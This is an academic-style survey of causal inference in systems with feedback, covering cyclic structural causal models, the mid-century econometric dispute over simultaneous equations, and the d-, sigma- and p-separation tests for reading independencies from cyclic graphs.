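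Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, accepts Dash's analysis but not its conclusion. Suppose a gas under a movable piston obeys pressure × volume = 4, and the weight on the piston keeps the pressure at 1, so the volume is 4. In the equilibrium model, pressure and temperature determine volume, and volume affects nothing. If we clamp the piston at volume 2, the pressure rises to 2, which the model fails to predict. But a model of the clamped piston can't predict what happens when someone lets go. Weinberger regards holding a variable and letting go of it as two physical actions, each with its own correct model, and sees no reason to reject only one of the models.

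This account of what equilibrium models mean is convincing. The model of the free piston correctly predicts the effects of heating the gas or adding weight. But to use such a model in practice, researchers have to know which variables they must not intervene on, and they can't learn that from equilibrium data.

The construction by Bongers, Blom and Mooij avoids the conflict because it never reorders the equations. For the bathtub, it gives depth the equation depth = depth + inflow − outflow and leaves the other two equations as they were. In the resulting cyclic SCM, do(depth = 1) gives (1, 1, 1), and the result is the same whether we intervene before or after the system settles. However, depth has a self-cycle, and the graph has an arrow from gravity to pressure even though changing gravity does not change the equilibrium pressure.

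In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Kalinin (2026) gives time a larger role, in the spirit of the economists Strotz and Wold, who required causes to come before their effects. For physical systems where every influence takes time to travel, Kalinin treats a loop at a single instant as an artefact of leaving time out of the model. Including time gives an acyclic model of the system as it settles. Once the system has settled, a law without a direction remains, such as the gas law from the first section.

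Kalinin calls such a law a *causal zero*. To intervene on one, we must name both the variable we hold and the variable that responds. For example, compressing a gas could change its pressure or its temperature, depending on whether it sits in a heat bath or under a constant weight. This requirement is close to Mooij's requirement that we name an equation, and Kalinin traces it to the labels of Mooij and colleagues. Kalinin also accepts cyclic SCMs as legitimate at a coarser level, so the disagreement is mostly about which description is fundamental.

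The main reply to these arguments for keeping time in the model is that researchers often can't observe how a system changes over time. Bongers, Blom and Mooij give the example of RNA sequencing, which measures many variables in a single cell but destroys the cell. Biologists can take a snapshot of thousands of cells but can't follow any one of them. Mooij and colleagues add that with only snapshots, a full model of the process is needlessly complicated. Knowing the order of events also isn't enough to tell what caused what, since an earlier event and a later one may share a cause.

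However, snapshots can replace time courses only if the systems have settled. An ecologist who counted rabbits and wolves once in each of a hundred valleys would find the valleys at different points in their cycles. The equilibrium equations would put every valley at (1, 1), but hardly any would be there.

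## Why did economists disagree about simultaneous equations?

Suppose buyers want Q = 10 − P loaves of bread at price P, while bakers offer Q = 2 + P. Both equations hold only if P = 4 and Q = 6. Economists call these equations *simultaneous* because we have to solve them together. From the 1940s to the 1960s, they argued over how to estimate such equations from data, whether real markets ever work this way, and whether a single equation in such a system describes a cause.

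### Why regression finds neither curve

In a real market, both curves shift from week to week. If U and V are random shifts, the equations become

- demand: Q = 10 − P + U
- supply: Q = 2 + P + V

Solving them gives P = 4 + (U − V)/2 and Q = 6 + (U + V)/2. Now suppose an economist records the price and quantity every week and fits a straight line to the points, which is called regression. The slope of demand is −1 and the slope of supply is +1. If U and V are independent, the slope of the fitted line is

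(var U − var V) / (var U + var V),

where var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies. If both curves shift equally, the slope is 0, as if price and quantity had nothing to do with each other. If the variance of demand is three times that of supply, the slope is 0.5. The line matches one of the curves only if that curve stays still while the other moves.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo analysed the problem in 1943 with the equations y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂. If ε₁ changes, y changes, and y then changes x through the second equation. So x is correlated with ε₁, and the average of y for a given x isn't ax. Regression estimates that average, so it doesn't estimate a.

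We can find the slope of demand by using something that shifts only supply, such as rain. Suppose that good rain adds 2 to supply at every price and doesn't affect how much bread people want. Supply becomes Q = 4 + P, so the price falls to 3 and the quantity rises to 7. The market has moved along the demand curve, and dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives its slope, −1. To find the slope of supply, we can use something that shifts only demand, such as wages. Starting again from the original curves, if higher wages add 2 to demand at every price, the price rises to 5 and the quantity to 7, which gives a slope of +1.

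With noisy data, the estimate for demand is cov(Z, Q)/cov(Z, P), where Z is rainfall and cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Philip Wright, the father of Sewall Wright, used this method in 1928. Variables like rainfall have been called *instrumental variables* since Olav Reiersøl's 1945 work.

The Cowles Commission, a research institute then in Chicago, built a general theory of *identification* on Haavelmo's work. A coefficient is identified if unlimited data would determine it. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) gives a necessary condition for linear models: an equation must leave out at least as many of the model's variables as there are other equations. The bread market has two equations, so each must leave out at least one variable. The demand equation leaves out rainfall, and the supply equation leaves out wages.

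These omissions are assumptions about causes. If a rainy season also made people want one more loaf at every price, the price would fall only to 3.5 and the quantity would rise to 7.5. The same calculation would then give demand a slope of −3.

The statistical part of the dispute was the easiest to settle. Bentzel and Hansen (1953), in *Om simultanitet i ekonomiska modeller*, report that everyone agreed regression fails for simultaneous systems. They asked whether economists ever had a reason to use such systems.

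### Who responds to whom?

The Swedish statistician Herman Wold thought that economists should normally use *causal chains*, in which each variable responds to things that have already happened. In a causal chain for the bread market, bakers decide how much to bake from last week's price, and the price then adjusts until buyers take all the bread:

- Q this week = 2 + (P last week) + V
- P this week = 10 − (Q this week) + U

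This model has no loop. If the shifts are independent of each other and of earlier shifts, regression correctly estimates both equations. Wold therefore considered regression "essentially sound" for most economic work.

For Wold, what regression estimates was closely tied to what an equation means. *A Generalization of Causal Chain Models* (Wold, 1960) compares causal chains and systems with feedback loops by whether their equations give conditional expectations, the average of one variable for given values of others. Under the usual assumptions, each equation in a chain does, but Haavelmo had shown that an equation in a loop generally does not.

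Wold also warned against reversing equations. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he blames the textbook market model for much of the obscurity in the debate, partly because it encourages this habit. Without noise, Q = 10 − P and P = 10 − Q are the same equation. But if Q = 10 − P + U, where P and U are independent and both have variance 1, the best straight-line prediction of P from Q has a slope of −0.5, not −1.

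Bentzel and Hansen returned to the question in *On recursiveness and interdependency in economic models* (1954) and partly agreed with Wold. They distinguished *original* models, which describe every person and every good in full, from *derived* models, which leave out or add up some of the details. They argued that an original model can always avoid loops if its time periods are short enough.

Bentzel and Hansen's argument relies on a scheme from the Stockholm school of economics, in which people form expectations, make plans, act, and then look at the results. A new period begins whenever they revise their plans. A demand curve is a conditional plan, such as "if the price is 3, I will buy 7", and it leads to a purchase only once someone has announced a price. Two people could depend on each other's actions at the same moment only if they had an agreement, as when a sales manager and a purchasing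 manager set their firm's price and orders together. Bentzel and Hansen would treat these managers as one decision-maker or model their negotiation step by step.

Derived models are another matter, and Bentzel and Hansen describe three ways in which a loop can appear in them.

One kind of loop comes from missing data on expectations. Suppose that people expect 0.9 times last year's income and spend 0.8 of what they expect. Spending is then 0.72 times last year's income, but we can't split 0.72 into its two factors from the records. An economist who wants to estimate the 0.8 can write spending as 0.8 times *this* year's income and treat the gap between expected and actual income as noise. But this year's income includes this year's spending, so the model has a loop.

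Adding up data over time can also create a feedback loop. Suppose each day's spending is 1 plus half the previous day's income. Total spending over a 365-day year is then 365 plus half the income from 31 December of the previous year to 30 December. That income is almost the same as the calendar year's income, so annual spending depends on annual income, which includes annual spending.

The third way a loop can arise is from adding up different people's actions. If B responds to A, C to B, and D to C, there is no loop among the individuals. But if an economist adds A's action to C's and B's to D's, each total affects the other. An intervention that raises the first total is then ambiguous, because it could raise A's action while holding C's fixed, or raise C's while holding A's fixed. These have the same effect on the second total only if B responds to A as strongly as D responds to C.

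Since economists almost always have data of this kind, Bentzel and Hansen thought simultaneous models were sometimes necessary. They asked only that anyone who uses one explain how the loop arose. This seems a better rule than Wold's, because it is consistent with causes taking time but doesn't assume that annual statistics record each step.

Wold later moved some way towards the other side too, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He interpreted the coefficients of a simultaneous system causally, in much the same way as those of a causal chain, except that people respond to the expected values of current variables instead of the actual ones.

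### Does the loop survive a shorter delay?

Wold and Strotz tried to reconcile the two sides in 1960. They proposed that a simultaneous system gets its causal meaning from an underlying chain, which the system either approximates or describes at equilibrium.

The economist Robert Strotz drew a harsher conclusion about the approximation. *Interdependence As a Specification Error* (Strotz, 1960) argues that ignoring even a very short delay in a causal chain is an error with lasting consequences. The right estimation method for the chain doesn't approach the right method for a model with no delay, however short the delay becomes.

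Whether regression works when the feedback is delayed depends on the noise. Suppose x and y each respond to the other after the same short delay. If the noise at each moment is independent of all earlier noise, the current noise in y is unrelated to the earlier value of x that y is responding to. Regression then works for any delay, however short, and fails only when the delay is zero. But if the noise changes smoothly, its current value is close to its value a moment ago, when it was already affecting y and, through y, x. Regression is then wrong for short delays as well.

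Strotz acknowledged that the analysis was exploratory and not fully rigorous. Fisher, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, reports that the economist Terence Gorman had suggested natural continuity assumptions for the noise, under which the usual methods for simultaneous equations are correct. For influences such as the weather or public confidence, continuous noise is surely more plausible than noise that starts afresh every second.

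Fisher also pointed out that even without the loop, regression works only if the noise in different equations is uncorrelated. A strike or a war affects many parts of an economy at once, so this condition will rarely hold in a model of the whole economy.

Franklin Fisher developed a condition for using a simultaneous model to approximate a chain with short delays in *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models* (1967), published in a later version in 1970. The chain's behaviour should get closer to the model's solution as the delays shrink, which restricts the coefficients the model can have.

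The bread market shows how this works. Suppose that bakers respond to the previous price after some delay, that there is no noise, and that we record only annual averages. As the delay shrinks, more rounds of adjustment fit into the year. Here are three supply curves that all cross the demand curve at P = 4 and Q = 6:

| Supply | Price in successive rounds, starting at 3 | Annual average as the delay shrinks |
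|---|---|---|
| Q = 4 + 0.5P | 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125, … | approaches 4 |
| Q = 2 + P | 3, 5, 3, 5, … | approaches 4 |
| Q = −2 + 2P | 3, 6, 0, 12, … | does not approach 4 |

With the second curve, the price never settles, but the simultaneous equations give its average correctly. With the third, the price's distance from 4 doubles every round, so shortening the delay makes the approximation worse. The equations still have a unique solution, but it doesn't describe this market.

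As in the previous section, the result depends on the process behind the equations. If the price instead rises smoothly whenever demand exceeds supply, and both quantities respond at once, all three markets settle at 4.

Robert Basmann raised a different objection to Wold and Strotz's claim. His *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations* (1963) presents a simultaneous model with correlated noise that is nevertheless causal, as a counterexample. "Non-triangular" means no ordering of the variables turns the equations into a chain. Strotz and Wold replied in the same issue.

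We can't always tell a chain from a loop by observation alone. If U and V in the bread market are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then P and Q are also independent. A model in which neither affects the other then fits the data just as well as supply and demand do. The two models differ only in what they predict would happen if something changed, so we need an intervention, or knowledge of how the market works, to choose between them.

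Wold was therefore largely right about timing in the underlying process, but this didn't justify using regression on annual data or make every simultaneous model a mistake.

### What does it mean to set a price?

Haavelmo explained what a coefficient means by asking what a government would want to know. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) considers this the start of the modern theory of interventions.

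In a simplified version of Haavelmo's example, people spend C = 20 + 0.6Y, where Y is national income, and investment is 20. Income is the sum of spending and investment, so Y = 100 and C = 80. If the government then holds income at 120 by adjusting its own expenditure, G, the spending equation still applies, so C = 92 and G = 120 − 92 − 20 = 8. The coefficient 0.6 measures how spending responds when someone *sets* income, even though a regression of spending on income would give a different number.

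Haavelmo changed the income equation by adding an adjustable term. As Pearl recounts, Strotz and Wold later simplified this by "wiping out" the equation for the controlled variable. The do-operator works the same way. This operation, which people now apply to cyclic models, comes partly from two critics of simultaneous equations.

Many people still found the idea hard to accept. In 1992, the economist Arthur Goldberger said that ax in Haavelmo's first equation is the expected value of y if x were fixed. The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it can't mean this, because ax isn't the average of y among cases with that value of x. Both quoted Haavelmo in support. According to Pearl, Goldberger was talking about E(Y | do(x)) and Wermuth about E(Y | x). This part of the dispute does seem to have been only about the meaning of causation.

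For the bread market, we still have to decide which equation do(P=3) removes. Q is 5 if we remove the demand equation and 7 if we remove the supply equation. But a law that caps the price at 3 removes neither. Buyers want 7 loaves and bakers offer 5, so the shops run out. The law breaks the assumption that demand equals supply, which is implicit in the two-equation model because it uses Q for both.

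Bongers and colleagues make this assumption a separate equation. With our numbers, their model is

- D = 10 − P
- S = 2 + P
- P = P + (D − S)

where D is the quantity demanded and S the quantity supplied. The third equation holds exactly when D = S. They derive it from a process in which the price rises at the rate D − S, so it stops changing only when the market clears. Thomas Richardson and James Robins had argued that no SCM could describe this market. Bongers and colleagues reply that one can, provided that a variable may appear in its own equation.

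The model gives these results:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| do(P=3) | D = 7, S = 5 |
| do(S=5) | D = 5, P = 5 |
| do(D=5) | S = 5, P = 3 |
| do(D=7, S=5) | no solution |
| do(D=6, S=6) | any price |

The process explains the last two rows. If demand stays at 7 and supply at 5, the price rises forever. If both stay at 6, the price stays wherever it started.

We can also use the model to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose the government fixed supply at 5 and the price turned out to be 5.5. What would the price have been with a supply of 7? Bongers and colleagues show that the answer is p + (s′ − s)/β, where p is the observed price, s and s′ are the actual and hypothetical supplies, and β is the slope of demand. Here the answer is 5.5 + 2/(−1) = 3.5. We don't need to know how far demand had shifted, because the observed price already reflects the shift.

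But do(P=3) is only one of several ways to arrive at a price of 3:

| What happens | Demand | Supply from bakers |
|---|---|---|
| A law caps the price at 3 | 7 | 5 |
| The government sells 2 loaves from storage | 7 | 5 |
| A good season adds 2 to supply | 7 | 7 |
| Demand falls by 2 at every price | 5 | 5 |

The second row shows Haavelmo's method, since the government adds an adjustable term and the market still clears. In the last two rows, nobody sets the price. It falls because something else has changed, and whether sales rise or fall depends on what changed.

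This is why "the effect of price on quantity" is ambiguous in a market. In *Reconsidering Causation*, LeRoy (2024) complains that many economists still don't specify what must be true of a formal model before one variable in it causes another. LeRoy had earlier proposed that a variable has a well-defined effect only if every way of changing it by a given amount has the same result. By this standard, price has no well-defined effect on quantity. The do-operator avoids the problem by specifying one kind of change, but whoever asks the question still has to check that it is the kind they mean.

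Wold had objected to systems that mix causal relations with equilibrium conditions. The objection has some force here, since the first equation describes what buyers do and the second what bakers do, but "demand equals supply" doesn't specify who changes the price. Bongers and colleagues can answer the objection because they start from a process in which the price adjusts. As with the bathtub in the previous section, the equilibrium equations alone don't determine which of them is the equation for price.

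### Heckman and Pinto against Pearl

The argument resumed in the 2010s, this time among people who all admired Haavelmo. In *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, Heckman and Pinto (2013) argue that Haavelmo's approach covers simultaneous equations and that Pearl's, which relies on directed acyclic graphs, in general does not.

They describe an intervention with a second, hypothetical model. To find the effect of X on Y, they replace X in the equation for Y with a new variable X̃ that is independent of all the other outside causes. The original X keeps its own equation. Ordinary conditional probabilities in the hypothetical model then give the effects of fixing X in the real one.

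The same method works for two variables that affect each other. In the equations Y₁ = g₁(Y₂, X₁, U₁) and Y₂ = g₂(Y₁, X₂, U₂), we replace Y₂ in the first equation with an independent Ỹ₂ and see how Y₁ responds. We can estimate this response from data using X₂, which affects Y₁ only through Y₂. Dividing the effect of X₂ on Y₁ by its effect on Y₂ gives the effect of Y₂ on Y₁, just as we used rainfall to find the slope of demand.

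Heckman and Pinto note that this estimate requires the two equations to have a solution, at least locally. If the variables are discrete, there may be no solution, or several. One can still write the hypothetical model for each equation, because the equation has a meaning apart from any equilibrium. However, they concede that this may be unsatisfying unless the real system keeps cycling over time.

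Their main complaint is about the *do-calculus*, Pearl's set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from a graph and observed probabilities. When an instrumental variable is available but hidden factors affect both cause and outcome, these rules can't determine the effect. Yet economists routinely estimate it by assuming the outcome's equation is linear.

In *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"*, Pearl (2013) replies that their operation of fixing a variable is equivalent to the do-operator. In the 2014 paper, Pearl adds that the basic principles of intervention also apply to simultaneous equations with cyclic graphs, though some calculations become harder. Researchers can still assume linearity when they use graphs, and they have used graphs to find instrumental variables in both acyclic and cyclic models.

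The do-operator works in cyclic models, as Pearl argues and do(P=3) in the bread market shows. But Heckman and Pinto are right that a graph alone often isn't enough to estimate an effect, and that rules designed for acyclic graphs need changing before we can use them on graphs with loops. The two sides were mostly addressing different questions, namely what an intervention means and which assumptions we may use to predict its result.

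One real difference is that Heckman and Pinto fix a variable along individual arrows, whereas the do-operator fixes it for everything that depends on it. Suppose the government pays bakers a subsidy of 2 per loaf. Buyers pay 3, bakers receive 5, and they trade 7 loaves. Heckman and Pinto can represent this by fixing the price at 3 in the demand equation and at 5 in the supply equation. With the do-operator, we first have to split the price into two variables, one for what buyers pay and one for what bakers receive.

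## Which independencies can be read from a graph with cycles?

Pearl's do-calculus relies on *d-separation*, a test that uses only the arrows of a causal graph to find variables that must be independent. The test is always correct for acyclic models with independent noise, but it sometimes gives wrong answers for models with loops. Since the 1990s, researchers have worked out which loops cause these errors and developed other tests for them.

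### From arrows to data

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. Suppose encouragement affects pupils' scores only through homework, so that the graph is a chain, encouragement → homework → score. Encouragement and score are then dependent, but they are independent among pupils who did the same amount of homework. Similarly, if encouragement is a common cause that raises both homework and reading, the two tend to go together, but they are independent among pupils who received equal encouragement.

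A common effect does the opposite. Suppose talent and homework are unrelated but both raise the score. Among pupils with the same score, those who did less homework tend to be more talented, so talent and homework become dependent once we know the score. Knowing something that depends on the score, such as a prize, also makes them dependent.

For larger graphs, we look at every path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point. A variable on a path is a *collider* if the arrows on both sides point at it, like the score in talent → score ← homework. A set of variables C blocks a path if

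1. C contains a non-collider on the path, or
2. the path has a collider such that C contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

C d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. In an acyclic model with independent noise, A and B are then independent given C. The test is also complete, meaning that if C leaves a path open, A and B are dependent given C in some model with the same graph.

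This lets us check a causal graph against data without intervening. If encouragement and score are still dependent among pupils who did equal homework, the chain is wrong. However, some graphs cannot be distinguished this way. A chain and a common cause imply the same independencies, so the data can distinguish either from a common effect but not from each other.

### A loop that breaks the test

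The second section used this model to show how an intervention can remove a solution:

- X1 = E1
- X2 = E2
- X3 = X1X4 + E3
- X4 = X2X3 + E4

The noise terms are independent standard normal variables. *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (Spirtes, 2013; first published in 1995) uses the model as a counterexample to d-separation.

The two paths between X1 and X2 are X1 → X3 → X4 ← X2 and X1 → X3 ← X4 ← X2. X3 is a non-collider on the first path and X4 is a non-collider on the second, so the set {X3, X4} blocks both. By d-separation, X1 and X2 should be independent given X3 and X4.

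To see that they aren't, we solve the last two equations:

X3 = (X1E4 + E3) / (1 − X1X2)

X4 = (X2E3 + E4) / (1 − X1X2)

If X1X2 is close to 1, we divide by a number close to zero, so X3 and X4 are usually huge. Moderate values of X3 and X4 are therefore evidence that X1X2 is not close to 1. If we then learn that X1 is 1, we can infer that X2 is probably not near 1.

The probability density confirms this. For fixed x3 and x4, it is a function of x1 alone, times a function of x2 alone, times |1 − x1x2|. The last factor can't be split into a part for x1 and a part for x2. When X3 and X4 are both 0, for example, the factor is 0 at X1 = X2 = 1 and 2 at X1 = 1, X2 = −1. (Spirtes prints the factor upside down, but the conclusion is the same.)

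The factor |1 − x1x2| is a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the equations stretch or squeeze small regions when they turn noise into values of the variables. In an acyclic model with additive noise, this factor is always 1, so it can't make variables dependent.

### Linear equations and discrete variables

In a linear version of the loop, X3 = aX1 + bX4 + E3 and X4 = cX2 + dX3 + E4. The factor is then |1 − bd|, which does not depend on x1 or x2, so d-separation gives the right answer. Spirtes and Jan Koster independently proved that d-separation works for all linear models with independent noise, with or without loops.

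In an acyclic model, a variable is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents. This simpler rule fails when there are loops, even linear ones. In the four-variable graph, the parents of X4 are X2 and X3, and X1 is not a descendant of X4. But X3 is a common effect of X1 and X4, so knowing X3 makes X1 and X4 dependent.

For non-linear models, Spirtes proposed changing the graph before applying d-separation. For each group of connected loops, one makes a *collapsed graph* as follows:

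1. Remove the arrows between the group's members.
2. Number the members in any order.
3. Draw an arrow from each member to every member with a higher number.
4. If an outside variable has an arrow to one member, draw arrows from it to all of them.

In the example, X1 and X2 now both point at X3 and X4. This makes X3 a common effect of X1 and X2, so the collapsed graph no longer implies the false independence. Spirtes proved that, under technical assumptions about the densities and the noise, any separation in the collapsed graph implies an independence that holds in the model.

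Pearl and Dechter (2013), in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, first published in 1996, tried to show that the original test still works for variables with finitely many values. This was a reasonable hope because such variables have no regions to stretch, so the probability of a combination of values is the total probability of the noise that produces it. They required only that the equations have one solution for every value of the noise.

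Their example has the same four-variable graph. X3 and X4 can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and their equations depend on two switches. The first is on if X1 or U3 is 1, and the second is on if X2 or U4 is 1, where U3 and U4 are the noise terms of X3 and X4. The four settings of the switches give the solutions (4, 4), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 2) for (X3, X4), so the values of X3 and X4 determine both settings. Knowing the settings gives information about X1 and about X2, but does not make X1 and X2 dependent.

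Neal showed in 2000 that the general theorem was wrong, using the seven-variable model described in the second section. The only paths between the coin flips X4 and X5 run through the downstream loop of X6 and X7, so X2 d-separates them. But that loop forces X2 to equal X4 + X5 (with 1 + 1 = 0), so X4 and X5 must be equal when X2 is 0.

Pearl and Dechter had assumed that equations downstream can't restrict variables upstream, because each equation gives its own variable a value whatever values the variable's parents take. This is true of a single equation but not of two equations in a loop.

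Pearl suggested to Neal that the unique solution should also be reachable from any starting values by repeatedly updating the variables in some order. Information would then travel only along the arrows. Neal's model fails this requirement because X6 and X7 flip forever from some starting values, whatever the order of updating. Neal accepted the added requirement but thought that having to check it made cyclic graphs less attractive.

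Forré and Mooij (2017), in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, repaired the theorem by requiring that the equations for a variable and all its ancestors have a unique solution by themselves. As the second section explained, this condition also prevents effects that run against the arrows. Neal's model does not meet it. The repaired theorem also covers discrete variables with infinitely many values, as well as hidden common causes.

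### Sigma-separation

These results do not cover non-linear loops of continuous variables, for which Forré and Mooij introduced *sigma-separation*. It uses strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of variables that can all reach one another by following arrows. In the four-variable graph, the components are {X1}, {X2} and {X3, X4}.

A set C sigma-blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

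1. C contains the first or last variable of the path.
2. The path has a collider that is neither in C nor an ancestor of a variable in C.
3. C contains a non-collider between the path's ends, and this non-collider points to a neighbour on the path that lies in a different strongly connected component.

C sigma-separates A from B if it sigma-blocks every path between them. The only difference from d-separation is that a known non-collider doesn't block a path if the variables it points to on that path are all in its own component. The two tests are the same for acyclic graphs, since each component contains a single variable.

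Knowing X3 doesn't block the path X1 → X3 → X4 ← X2, because X3 is a non-collider that points to X4, which is in the same component. X4 is a collider, and knowing it opens the path, so {X3, X4} does not sigma-separate X1 from X2. If we know neither X3 nor X4, the colliders block both paths, so X1 and X2 are sigma-separated, which correctly implies that they are independent.

A known variable still blocks a path that follows an arrow from it out of its loop. Suppose we add X5 = X3 + E5, where E5 is independent noise. The arrow X3 → X5 leads out of the component, so X3 sigma-separates X1 from X5. But no set of variables sigma-separates two variables in the same loop, because a path of arrows joins them without leaving the component.

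### Replacing a loop by its solution

The proof that sigma-separation works turns the cyclic model into an acyclic one with the same solutions. Bongers and colleagues explain this *acyclification* for SCMs:

1. Divide the variables into strongly connected components.
2. Solve the equations of each component together, treating the noise and the variables outside the component as given.
3. Replace the equations of the component with these solutions.

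For the product model, step 2 gives the two formulas with 1 − X1X2 in the denominator. They express X3 and X4 using only X1, X2 and the noise terms E3 and E4, so the loop is gone. Because each noise term appears in both formulas, E3 and E4 now act as hidden common causes of X3 and X4.

We can do the same to a graph without knowing the equations. We replace every arrow into a component with arrows from the same source to all its members. We then remove the arrows inside the component and join each pair of its members with a two-headed arrow, which stands for a hidden common cause. Applying d-separation to this graph gives the same results as applying sigma-separation to the original. Spirtes's collapsed graph uses ordinary arrows between the members instead.

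The acyclic model matches the original only for observations. In the original product model, do(X3=2) gives X4 = 2X2 + E4. In the acyclic model, X3 does not appear in the formula for X4, so the intervention leaves X4 unchanged. We can use the acyclic model to find independencies, but we need the original equations to predict the effects of an intervention.

### When the guarantees hold

Sigma-separation guarantees independence if the equations of every strongly connected component have exactly one solution for almost every value of the noise and every value of the variables outside the component. The product model meets this condition only if X1X2 can never be 1. Even then, the factor 1 − x1x2 still links X1 and X2.

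Bongers and colleagues show that a model can have at least one solution and still violate the independencies read from its graph. In their example, two variables have the equations X1 = X1 and X2 = X2. Any values satisfy these equations, so both variables can equal the result of the same coin flip. They are then perfectly dependent, although the graph has no path between them.

An intervention can also break the condition by splitting a component into smaller ones that lack a unique solution. Simple SCMs, which have a unique solution for every subset of their equations, avoid this problem. For them, sigma-separation remains valid after every hard intervention and for counterfactuals.

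The stronger test, d-separation, works if the whole model has a unique solution and at least one of these is true:

- The model is acyclic.
- All the endogenous variables are discrete, and the equations for each variable and its ancestors have a unique solution by themselves.
- The equations are linear, each contains noise that makes a difference, and the noise has a joint density.

If a discrete model, or a linear model with suitable noise, meets the condition for sigma-separation, it also meets the condition for d-separation. Sigma-separation is therefore needed mainly for loops of continuous variables with non-linear equations.

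D-separation also works for some of those models. Forré and Mooij prove that it does if, roughly, we can recover the noise from the variables and the Jacobian determinant splits into factors that fit the graph. For example, if X3 = X1² + bX4 + E3 and the equation for X4 is linear, the factor is still |1 − bd|. In the product model, d-separation fails because X1 and X2 change how strongly X3 and X4 affect each other.

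### Predicting effects and discovering graphs

Many methods for acyclic models also work for simple cyclic models if sigma-separation replaces d-separation. These include Pearl's do-calculus; the back-door criterion, a rule for choosing which variables to hold equal in a comparison; and an algorithm by Jin Tian for calculating effects from observational data. This answers part of Heckman and Pinto's complaint, but it doesn't replace their assumption of linearity, because a graph contains no information about the form of the equations.

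Causal discovery infers which graphs could explain the independencies in data. It needs to assume *faithfulness*, which means that the data have no independencies beyond those the graph implies. The bread market violates this assumption if supply and demand shift equally, because price and quantity are then independent even though each affects the other.

Thomas Richardson's *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs* (2013), first published in 1996, builds on Spirtes's result that data from linear models can reveal that a loop exists. The linear version of the four-variable model makes X1 and X2 independent both unconditionally and given X3 and X4. Spirtes reports that no acyclic graph implies exactly the same independencies, even with extra variables. But Richardson noticed that the data don't show whether X1 points to X3 and X2 to X4, or X1 points to X4 and X2 to X3.

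When only sigma-separation holds, independencies can't prove that there is a loop, because every cyclic graph has an acyclification that implies the same independencies. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) uses this fact to study Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a standard algorithm designed for acyclic models with hidden common causes. FCI returns a *partial ancestral graph*, which shows what all graphs that fit the data have in common.

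Mooij and Claassen prove that if the data come from a simple SCM and are faithful in the sense of sigma-separation, the unmodified FCI algorithm gives output that is correct and as informative as independencies allow. This explains why, in earlier simulations, FCI was about as accurate on data from cyclic models as on data from acyclic ones. We can use the output to find some causes and direct causes and to rule out others. We can also rule out certain hidden common causes and loops.

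An algorithm that Forré and Mooij designed in 2018 for models with cycles could handle only about five to seven variables, whereas FCI can handle hundreds or even thousands if the graph has few arrows.

The faithfulness assumption is a substantial restriction. In the linear four-variable model, X1 and X2 are independent given X3 and X4, but {X3, X4} does not sigma-separate them. Sigma-separation therefore doesn't imply this independence, and the theorem about FCI doesn't apply. The same happens with discrete loops. Richardson's NL-CCD algorithm needs only faithfulness in the sense of d-separation, so it can handle these loops, but it assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

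Christopher Meek proved that the set of unfaithful coefficients or probabilities has measure zero in acyclic models that are linear with normal noise or whose variables take finitely many values. In 2021, Bongers and colleagues knew of no similar result for sigma-separation.

### P-separation for several solutions

Ann and Bob each go to the party if the other does. Sigma-separation doesn't help here because their loop has two solutions. Ferradini and colleagues designed p-separation for such models. It is used with their probability rule, which cuts each loop, fills in the missing value with a random guess, and keeps only the cases where the guess matches the value the model then produces.

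Cutting the loops gives an acyclic graph with an extra variable, T, for each cut. T records whether the guess was right, so it is a common effect of the guess and the variable the guess stands for. We always know T's value because we keep only the right guesses. C *p-separates* A from B if C and all the T variables together d-separate A from B for at least one way of cutting the loops. One way is enough because an unnecessary cut can add a connection that doesn't affect the probabilities.

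The test is sound and complete for all models with finitely many values, except those in which no possible noise value gives a solution. It also handles Neal's model correctly. Any cut in the loop of X6 and X7 adds a T that depends on both X4 and X5, so X2 does not p-separate X4 from X5.

In the four-variable graph, X1 and X2 are p-separated given X3 and X4, but not without conditioning. Sigma-separation gives the opposite result in both cases.

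Suppose Ann and Bob each have to work on half of all evenings, independently of each other. Let X1 and X2 say whether Ann and Bob are free, and X3 and X4 whether they go to the party. Someone who has to work stays at home, and someone who is free goes exactly if the other goes. There are two solutions when both are free and one otherwise. We can compare the rule of Ferradini and colleagues with the even split from the third section, which leaves the noise distribution unchanged:

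| Chance that Bob has to work | Ferradini and colleagues | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is free | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Ann has to work | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ann is free, and both stay at home | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ann has to work, and both stay at home | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the rule of Ferradini and colleagues, Ann's and Bob's jobs are dependent overall but independent on evenings when both stay at home. Under the even split, they are independent overall but dependent on those evenings. P-separation is therefore reliable only if one accepts the probability rule behind it, or if the model has a unique solution, because the two rules then agree.

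The restriction to finitely many values also matters. Ferradini and colleagues point out that no finite model in their framework can reproduce the dependence in examples like the product model. Neal notes that rounding the variables to a finite grid doesn't help, because it leads to missing or multiple solutions.

### B-separation and variables that others determine

Mooij's *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* introduces B-separation for the graphs from the fifth section, which have separate nodes for equations and variables. Simon's method divides such a graph into clusters of equations and variables that we have to solve together. Arrows run from variables to the later clusters that use them.

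At equilibrium, a bathtub's outflow equals its inflow, so if we know the inflow, we also know the outflow. Measuring the outflow then gives us no more information about the pressure, so outflow and pressure are independent given inflow. We can't read this independence from the graph using ordinary d-separation, because an arrow joins outflow to pressure.

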